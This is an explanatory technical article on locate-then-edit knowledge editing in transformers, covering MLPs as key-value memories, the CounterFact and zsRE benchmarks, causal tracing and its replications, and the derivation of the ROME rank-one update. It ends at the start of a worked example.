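# Editing factual recall in transformers by changing the subject's representation at a chosen layer

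## Facts, hidden states and the tests an edit must pass

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model recalls about a particular fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Language models learn many facts during training, some of them wrong and many soon out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is prohibitively expensive. Locate-then-edit methods instead directly calculate a change to the model's weights. A researcher first identifies where in the network the model recalls facts about a subject, then alters a weight matrix there so that the model represents the subject differently. After such an edit, a model that used to place the Space Needle in Seattle might place it in Paris.

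*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT. Many later editors, including AlphaEdit (2025), start from MEMIT's equations.

### How a transformer builds up a hidden state

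A transformer, the network design behind these models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name "Chrome" can be split into tokens, the last of which is "rome". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model used in much of the early editing work, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

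Each layer makes two contributions. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in these models it looks only at the current token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one token's vector at a time. The layer adds both results to the hidden state it received:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. An editor can change the hidden state at layer 8 by changing what one MLP adds, or by spreading the same change over several MLPs at or below that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

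Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Space" in "The Space Needle" cannot depend on "Needle". The last subject token is the first position where the hidden state can depend on the whole name. Locate-then-edit methods work at this position, and the main evidence for that choice comes from causal tracing, an activation experiment described in the next section.

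Inside the MLP there are two weight matrices:

m(l) = W σ(W_in x)

The input x is a normalised version of the token's vector. The matrix W_in expands it, typically to four times its width. The function σ then passes some of the resulting numbers on and suppresses others, and W, the matrix that locate-then-edit methods change, brings the result back to the original width. In some models, such as GPT-J, attention and the MLP run side by side, so the MLP's input does not include the attention output of its own layer, but the running sum has the same form.

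### The MLP as a memory

The choice of W is based on earlier work on what MLPs do. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP acts as a lookup table. In their account, every row of the first matrix is a key, a pattern that the MLP compares with the incoming vector. The closeness of the match sets a coefficient that weights a corresponding value vector in the second matrix. The MLP's output is the weighted sum of all the value vectors.

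To test this, they took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 such keys per layer and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

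The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggested that lower layers may work in a different vector space from the output vocabulary, in which case the test would miss whatever those layers store. This matters for editing methods, which mostly act on the early and middle layers. The general picture has held up reasonably well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returned to the same decomposition and compared it favourably with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split hidden states into readable features.

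Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. This is a reason to treat the whole pattern of activation as the unit, as ROME does. Meng and colleagues replaced the neuron-by-neuron view with the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson had each described in 1972.

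On this view W alone is the memory. A key k is the entire vector that enters W at the last subject token, and it identifies the subject. A value v is the vector that W should output in response, and it carries what the model recalls about that subject. (Neither has anything to do with the "keys" and "values" inside attention.) Put many keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V, and the memory is a matrix that satisfies

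WK ≈ V

with the smallest possible squared error. If the keys all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the solution is simply W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, and multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because every other term vanishes.

Real keys overlap, so changing the output for one key also affects others. Suppose an editor wants the output for k₁ to change by some vector u and adds the matrix u k₁ᵀ to W. The output for k₁ changes by u, but the output for any other key k also changes, by (k₁·k) u, where k₁·k measures how far the two keys point the same way. A subject whose key resembles the edited one therefore receives part of the edit. Much of the algebra in ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit is meant to reduce this spillover.

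### What an edit is

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt expresses the subject and relation in words. For these methods, a model knows the fact if it continues the prompt with the object. An edit replaces (s, r, o) with (s, r, o*), where o* is the new object. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The latest model of iPhone is" with "iPhone 16", which an edit would change to a newer iPhone. The triple has a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" have different subjects, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

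Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the new answer. Hypernetwork methods train a second network to predict the weight change, while locate-then-edit methods choose a site in advance and mostly use a formula to solve for the change there. External-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged, store the new facts outside them, and retrieve those facts for relevant prompts.

Researchers apply edits in three ways. In single editing, they change one fact, test the model, and restore the original weights before the next case. In batch editing, they insert many facts with one joint update, so no two requests can assign different objects to the same subject and relation. In sequential editing, each update starts from the model produced by the previous update, so that Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Δᵢ, and damage can accumulate.

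Batch and sequential editing often occur together, and the mix greatly affects the results. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, inserted 1,000 facts into the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, either 1, 10 or 100 at a time. MEMIT got 76.2% of the edited prompts right when the facts were inserted 100 at a time, in ten successive updates, but none right when they were inserted 1 or 10 at a time. An editor's success rate therefore means little unless we know how many updates the model went through.

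### CounterFact and zsRE

Nearly all of this work relies on two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper because they thought existing tests were too easy, since the answer to be inserted was often already likely under the model. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert. The records are built from true triples in Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, and handwritten prompt templates for each relation. The false object comes from another triple with the same relation, so one city replaces another, for example.

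One record changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara, its real location, to Glasgow. The record contains one prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of it, ten prompts about other institutions with headquarters in Ankara, and a set of openings for the model to continue freely.

| Test | Example prompt from the record | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow |
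| Generalisation | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow |
| Specificity | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara |
| Free text | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" | Fluent text that suits Glasgow |

The ten neighbourhood prompts concern the Turkish Red Crescent, a football club, a bank and the national intelligence organisation, among others. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours of this kind because subjects that share a relation and an object should lie close together in the model's vector space, so the edit is most likely to change their answers to "Glasgow" by accident. The record has no prompts for other facts about Gazi University, such as its country, which should change along with the city, or its founding date, which should not.

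The other, older dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), began in 2017 as a question-answering task, and researchers later adapted it for editing. Its facts are true. A typical record sets the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service to 1958 and provides the question, a rewording of it, and one unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. The unrelated question is the only test of specificity, and its subject is drawn at random from the dataset.

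The zsRE test, which uses unrelated questions, is weak because it misses leakage into similar subjects. In the ROME paper, unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly, and the figure stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with seven different methods. Plain fine-tuning scored 23.2% and so seemed almost harmless, but the same kind of fine-tuning cut the score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%. The zsRE test does detect widespread damage. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, specificity fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

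zsRE is also difficult to use with modern chat-tuned models. Park and colleagues note that such a model tends to reply to a question with a full sentence, so its first token is often "the" or "he" and the expected answer comes later or not at all. When they tried to keep only the zsRE records whose answers LLaMA3 already produced, including those to the unrelated questions, 144 of 19,086 remained, so they instead measured specificity against the model's own reply before the edit.

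### Scoring an edit

Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the prompt used to make them. Generalisation is the share that work on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is the share of prompts about other subjects on which the model still gives the same answer as before the edit.

Fluency tests check for a cruder failure, in which the edited model keeps repeating the new object. The usual measure is the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences in the model's generated text, which drops when the text becomes repetitive. Unedited GPT-J scores about 622 on the published scale. After unconstrained fine-tuning on a single CounterFact edit, it averaged 388, and some passages were little more than "Frankfurt" repeated. Many papers add a consistency score, which compares the vocabulary of the generated text with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects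 that actually have the new property.

The overall score is usually the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity (three divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a very low result on any one of them pulls it down sharply. In the ROME paper, fine-tuned GPT-J reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalisation but only 10.3% specificity. The harmonic mean of these figures is 25.5, while their ordinary average is 69.

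All of these percentages depend on what counts as the model giving an answer, and the definition varies between metrics. Under the original CounterFact metrics, an edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to o* than to the old object, and a neighbouring fact survives if the old object is still more likely than o*. The original zsRE metrics require the right answer to be the model's top choice out of the whole vocabulary. MEMIT's efficacy scores after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, 98.9% on CounterFact and 96.7% on zsRE, therefore measure different things.

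The comparison is the more lenient rule. Suppose that after the Gazi University edit the model gives Glasgow a probability of 2%, Ankara 1% and Istanbul 30%. The edit counts as a success because Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, even though the model would answer "Istanbul". The rule is also lenient about specificity. If the model's answer for the Turkish Red Crescent also changes to Istanbul, that neighbouring fact still counts as intact as long as Ankara remains more probable than Glasgow.

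Both rules remain in use. *HiEdit* (2026) applies the pairwise comparison to all three CounterFact measures, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) keeps the original split between the datasets. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) and *Moir* (2026) describe both kinds of measure. Park and colleagues' main results include exact match, which requires every token of the answer to be the model's top choice. They include it because they consider an edit useful only if it shows up in what the model writes.

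Scores for paraphrases and neighbours can look very different under the stricter rule. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an edit as successful only if the new answer has the highest probability. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, their best-performing variant of MEMIT had 98.8% efficacy but 54.4% generalisation and 11.3% specificity. A specificity figure that low is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score, because a model can also fail the top-answer test on facts it never knew. Park and colleagues therefore keep only CounterFact facts that the unedited model answers correctly, so that specificity starts at 100%. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA3 in steps of 100, AlphaEdit scored 97.3% on efficacy and 88.7% on generalisation but 31.0% on specificity, which means the model had lost more than two-thirds of the neighbouring answers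 it used to get right.

Even for exact match, these papers usually use teacher forcing: when an answer has several tokens, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking each later one. If the score is an average over tokens, a model that would have got the first token wrong can still get credit for the second. Letting the model write its whole answer unaided is a harder test, and a later section covers the results.

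## Finding the recall site by restoring hidden states

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using an experiment they called causal tracing. They damaged the model's representation of the subject's name so that the model no longer produced the correct answer, then restored one undamaged hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The experiment adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Activation patching is a broader term for experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another.

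### Three runs on one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Tracing it takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the researcher passes the prompt through the model and saves the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens and lets the model continue as usual. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The model can still read "is in downtown", but it has lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt concerns.
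3. In the restored run, the researcher applies the noise again but overwrites one hidden state, such as that of "Needle" after layer 15, with the vector saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point normally, and the other subject tokens stay corrupted.

Write P[o] for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\*[o] for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*,restored[o] for its probability in the restored run. Then

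total effect = P[o] − P\*[o]

indirect effect = P\*,restored[o] − P\*[o]

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% once the researcher restores the state at "Needle". The total effect of the noise is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 30 points, or 60% of the total effect. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of indirect effects, which the researcher can average over many facts.

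### Results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could recall. They selected these by having the model continue CounterFact prompts and keeping texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They repeated each run with ten different draws of noise. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

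Two places in the grid had large indirect effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that token's final state. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring a single vector there recovered nearly half of the probability that the noise had removed. An appendix, however, gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this layer, which would put the effect nearer 6.5 points. The best layer varied between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the average restored probability was 19.5%.

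A hidden state is a running sum of attention and MLP outputs, so restoring it does not show which of the two supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, which suggested to them that the information accumulates over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, with the largest effect when the ten layers were centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs had an effect of at most 1.6 points. Attention had the larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where its effect was largest when the layers were centred on layer 32. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so these results locate the effects only to within a broad range of layers.

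### Severing the MLPs

Suppose a researcher restores the clean state of "Needle" at layer 5 and the model answers "Seattle" again. That state may already have contained the location, or it may only have identified the Space Needle, and the MLPs in later layers may have supplied the location once their input was nearly clean.

To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs. They recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run, then forced the model to use them in the restored run. The restored vector could still pass upwards through the running sum, and attention could still use it, but the outputs of the later MLPs no longer depended on it.

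Severing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but left nearly all of the effect of states in higher layers. Severing attention did not cause this change. This fits the second explanation, in which low-layer states identify the subject, the middle MLPs use that to add facts about it, and higher-layer states already contain those facts. MEMIT later used causal tracing to choose the range of layers it edits.

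From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that factual recall takes place in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. On this account, the outputs of these MLPs add up in the subject's hidden state, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They based this on earlier work in which reordering a transformer's layers had little effect on its behaviour.

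### Exceptions and other models

Some subjects do not fit the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and some of the information seems to pass through attention at "Media". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the prediction depends on "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" contributes little. The prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seems to come mainly from the title "Madame", which suggests a guess based on the sort of person she was. In another case, no part of a musician's name was decisive, and the prediction that the musician played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt. An editor that always uses the last subject token treats all of these subjects as if that token were decisive, as it is for the Space Needle.

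Meng and colleagues found the same overall pattern in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters, 44 layers), with a large MLP effect at the last subject token. Attention in the first few layers at that token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that a model with fewer layers may have to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, when they corrupted one extra token after the subject or matched the noise to the actual distribution of embeddings. Much weaker noise barely disturbed the answer, so there was little to restore.

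### Evidence from blocking parts of the model

Tracing damages the input and repairs one hidden state. A researcher can also leave the input alone and disable part of the computation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using about 1,200 CounterFact queries on each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last prompt token to chosen earlier tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

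Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut the probability by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

To see what the subject's hidden state contained by then, they converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. As with the value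 vectors discussed earlier, such rankings are less reliable in early layers, but the difference between the MLP and attention results is large.

These results support the view that the last subject token and the MLPs are important to recall, with two qualifications. Geva and colleagues found that the early MLPs, below the middle band that Meng and colleagues emphasised, also supply facts about the subject. They also found that attention helps select the answer as well as copying it. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, but for 68.2% of queries it ranked first in the attention output at the query's last token in at least one layer. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Some factual associations therefore appear to be stored in attention weights, which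 ROME and MEMIT do not edit.

### How the choice of corruption changes the trace

Gaussian noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training, so the corrupted run may be abnormal in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The replacement prompt is ordinary text with a different answer. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

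With noise, they saw the familiar peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was no longer prominent, and across different window sizes it was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. Part of the difference may arise because replacing one landmark with another leaves intact whatever the two have in common, so there is less for restoration to recover. But Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model more generally. In a separate task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and certain attention heads normally give that name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, these heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct them repaired their attention after a replacement but not under noise.

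Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they do not conclude that the noise results were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

The method of scoring also matters. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct object. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the alternative ("Paris" minus "Rome"). They added up the effects across layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

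| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the measure, restoring the middle tokens of the name had a larger total effect than restoring the last token. Replacing the subject, which is the better-behaved corruption, gave a higher ratio of last-token to middle-token effect than noise did on both measures. This strengthens the case for the last token, although the results with replacement also weaken the case for a particular band of layers.

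Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLPs with the sum of their separate effects. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability. The joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the height of the summed effects, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering at layers within the group. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the group as a whole.

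### Tracing in current open models

Since 2025, researchers have repeated these experiments on newer model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models, using 100 known facts for each. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar early MLP effect at the last subject token. Qwen models, and the DeepSeek models built on them, also had a strong effect from early attention at that token. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers where each kind of effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

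| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the severing test, the MLPs mattered most in every model. When Choe and colleagues instead set the outputs of early layers to zero, disabling attention in the Qwen-based models greatly reduced the number of subject-related words they produced. They concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention, and that the severing test had missed this because information can bypass a severed attention layer.

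Another possibility is that early attention matters because it brings the rest of the subject's name into the last subject token. If it fails, "Needle" never combines with "Space", and the MLPs cannot identify the subject, wherever the facts are stored. The severing test would hardly detect this role, because the earlier subject tokens are still corrupted in the restored run. Whether or not the researcher freezes attention, it brings in damaged information from those tokens. The results show that early attention matters for recall in Qwen models, but not whether it stores facts or combines the tokens of a name.

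Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found some early effect from attention in Qwen2.5-7B, but the MLPs had the main effect, as in LLaMA-3-8B. They ran the same test on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In these models every token can attend to the whole prompt, so the first word of a name can draw on the last. The earlier explanation, that the last subject token is the first position with access to the full name, therefore does not apply. The early-to-middle MLPs at that token were still the main early site in both models. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

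The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo expressed each indirect effect as a share of the total effect for the same fact, and grouped the facts by the model's confidence in the clean run. Peak recovery at the last subject token was 65% to 86% in LLaMA and 17% to 31% in LLaDA. The gap remained for facts on which the two models were equally confident, so recall in LLaDA appears to involve more layers and positions. In both diffusion models, disabling MLPs in an otherwise normal run identified nearly the same layers as tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

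The pattern also appears for queries with several correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports causal traces in which MLPs dominate in early layers at the subject and attention peaks in middle layers at the last token.

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) replaced noise with pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same prompt with 2020. They copied the hidden state at the last subject token from one run into the other. In all four models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the score of the team for the copied year and lowered the score of the other year's team. The effect peaked in the middle layers, and the scores of the player's other teams hardly changed. A general "2010" direction, estimated from other subjects,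 reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the information in the state was specific to the subject.

This is good evidence for the last subject token as a recall site, because both prompts are ordinary text. It does not separate the contribution of the MLPs from that of attention, since Niwa and colleagues copied the whole hidden state. They also found a second route, in which the last token of the prompt attends directly to the year and MLPs in the upper layers use it to favour the right answer. The model used both routes for most queries. For facts that change over time, the subject's hidden state therefore carries only part of the information that determines the answer.

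### From hidden states to weights

A large indirect effect shows that a state carries enough information to help recover the answer when the subject's embeddings are corrupted. The experiments that disable parts of the model show that the subject's state and the MLPs that build it also matter on an undamaged prompt. Neither kind of experiment changes any weights. Restoring the state at layer 15 restores everything the model has added up to that point, so it does not show which matrix supplied the fact. Restoring an MLP's output narrows the search, but that output depends on the MLP's input as well as its weights, so a clean output may reflect what earlier layers had already computed. Researchers have tested separately whether the layers with the largest effects are also the best ones to edit, by editing different layers.

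Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also give direct evidence against assigning a fact to a single layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For layers outside the set, they substituted activations from a prompt about a different subject, such as Bill Gates for Angela Merkel. If the model still gave Merkel's mother tongue, it did not need those layers.

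On average, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This processing nearly always took several layers, but the model could skip at least one layer along the way in 33% of LLaMA cases and 79% of Qwen cases. For more than 80% of facts in both models, a second, usually deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments show that the model can use these alternative layers when forced to, but the researchers could not determine whether it does so in an ordinary run.

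## Editing one fact in one layer: the ROME method

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test their tracing result. If the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject, changing one MLP's weights should change a fact the model recalls. ROME edits a single matrix, the second MLP matrix W of one layer. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in their traces. A later section covers their tests of many other layers and tokens. They presented the method as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for editing at scale.

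To make an edit, the researcher computes a key k that identifies the subject, searches for a value v that makes the model give the new object, and then solves for the change that makes W return v for k while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. This takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card. Hypernetwork editors take about a tenth of a second per edit but need hours or days of training first.

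### Computing the key

To get the key for the Space Needle, the researcher runs a text ending in "The Space Needle" through the model and records the vector that enters W at the last subject token. This vector also depends on whatever comes before the name. ROME therefore averages it over several random openings:

k = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N openings that the model generated, and k(xⱼ + s) is the vector recorded for that text. The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens, but Appendix E.5 describes 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10.

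The exact number of openings seems to matter little. Meng and colleagues report an overall CounterFact score of 89.2 with either 20 or 60 openings. Adding ten openings of 50 tokens raised it only to 89.3, but using none lowered it to 86.1. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, showed that averaging the keys mainly helps an edit carry over to new wordings. They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, restoring the model after each one. Edits worked on 95.8% of paraphrases with averaged keys and 88.7% with keys from the bare prompt. Specificity was almost the same, at 76.4% and 76.3%.

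Words after the subject cannot affect the key, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key. After an edit to the location, W returns the new value for both prompts, so that value must encode the new location without changing the other facts the model recalls about the building.

### Finding the new value

No formula gives the value directly, so ROME finds it by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train neural networks. The model's weights stay as they are. The researcher replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, checks what the model then predicts, and adjusts z to reduce this loss:

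loss(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z[o\* | xⱼ + p] + D_KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

P_z stands for the model's predictions with z in place and P for its ordinary predictions. The prompt p expresses the fact to change, such as "The Space Needle is in". The first term, again averaged over random openings, falls as the new object o\* becomes more probable after p. The vector with the lowest loss becomes v.

The second term uses a different prompt, p′, of the form "{subject} is a". It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. It penalises any z that changes how the model would continue "The Space Needle is a". The aim is to change one property of the subject while keeping it the same kind of thing.

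Meng and colleagues ran at most 20 steps and stopped early if the loss fell to 0.05. Because the KL term cannot be negative, a loss that low means that o\* has an average probability of at least 95%. The formula in their main text shows no weighting factor for the KL term, but their appendix sets one to 100, so it is unclear how strongly they weighted it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used 0.0625. Later editing methods often add a separate safeguard, a cap on how far the subject's vector may move, which has its own section below.

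### Essence drift

The KL penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", in which an edit to one property changes what the subject is. When they used a constrained form of fine-tuning to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL began to describe the island as a university campus. After a ROME edit, the model instead described the island as surrounded by "the stunning Loch Lomond", which fits the new location and still treats the subject as an island.

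The penalty did not always work. One CounterFact record changes the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL sometimes still treated Sonic Drift 2 as a game, but in another passage called it a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J still treated it as a game after the same edit, and Meng and colleagues suggest that larger models may preserve a subject's character better because they have more capacity. The penalty also compares only the predictions that follow one short phrase, so a value can leave those predictions intact and still change what the model writes about the subject elsewhere.

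### Solving for the weight change

With k and v in hand, the remaining step is to change W so that it returns v for k. Very many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for a set of preserved keys, K₀, sampled from ordinary text. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, state the problem most simply. Write the new matrix as W′ = W + Δ and choose Δ to minimise

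‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² = ‖ΔK₀‖², subject to W′k = v

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Let C = K₀K₀ᵀ be the key covariance, and let u = v − Wk be the change in output that the edit needs. The constraint then becomes Δk = u. The standard way to handle an exact constraint is to add it to the objective with an unknown vector L, called a Lagrange multiplier:

½‖ΔK₀‖² − Lᵀ(Δk − u)

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

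ΔC = Lkᵀ, and so Δ = L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

because C is symmetric. Putting this into Δk = u gives L(kᵀC⁻¹k) = u. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so dividing by it yields the ROME update:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The added matrix is one column vector times one row vector. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

Bau, Liu and colleagues derived this rule before ROME, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), for networks that generate images. In one example, they changed how a network drew the tops of church towers, and trees then grew from the towers in every image. They noted that the vector C⁻¹k depends only on the keys, so the new value affects only L. Their convolutional layers included nonlinear steps, so they had to search for L numerically. In a transformer's MLP, W is a plain matrix, so the formula gives L directly.

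Because the constraint is exact, some choices also have no effect on the solution. Multiplying C by a constant has no effect because the constant cancels, so C can be either a sum or an average over keys. *Moir* proves that the same update also remains optimal when errors in some directions of the layer's output are weighted more heavily than errors in others. The formula can therefore protect some inputs more than others, but weighting the output errors cannot make it protect some kinds of output more than others.

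The original code did not quite follow the formula. Gupta and colleagues found that it used the averaged key k in some places and the bare-prompt key, k°, in others:

Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

This still returns v for the bare prompt. But while kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive, the mixed product kᵀC⁻¹k° can be close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can make the update enormous. For a minority of facts the updates were abnormally large, and a single one could wreck the model (see the section on long sequences of edits). When edits were made separately, the mistake made little difference to average scores on GPT-2 XL, where the original code scored 89.4 overall and the corrected code 89.2.

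### A worked example

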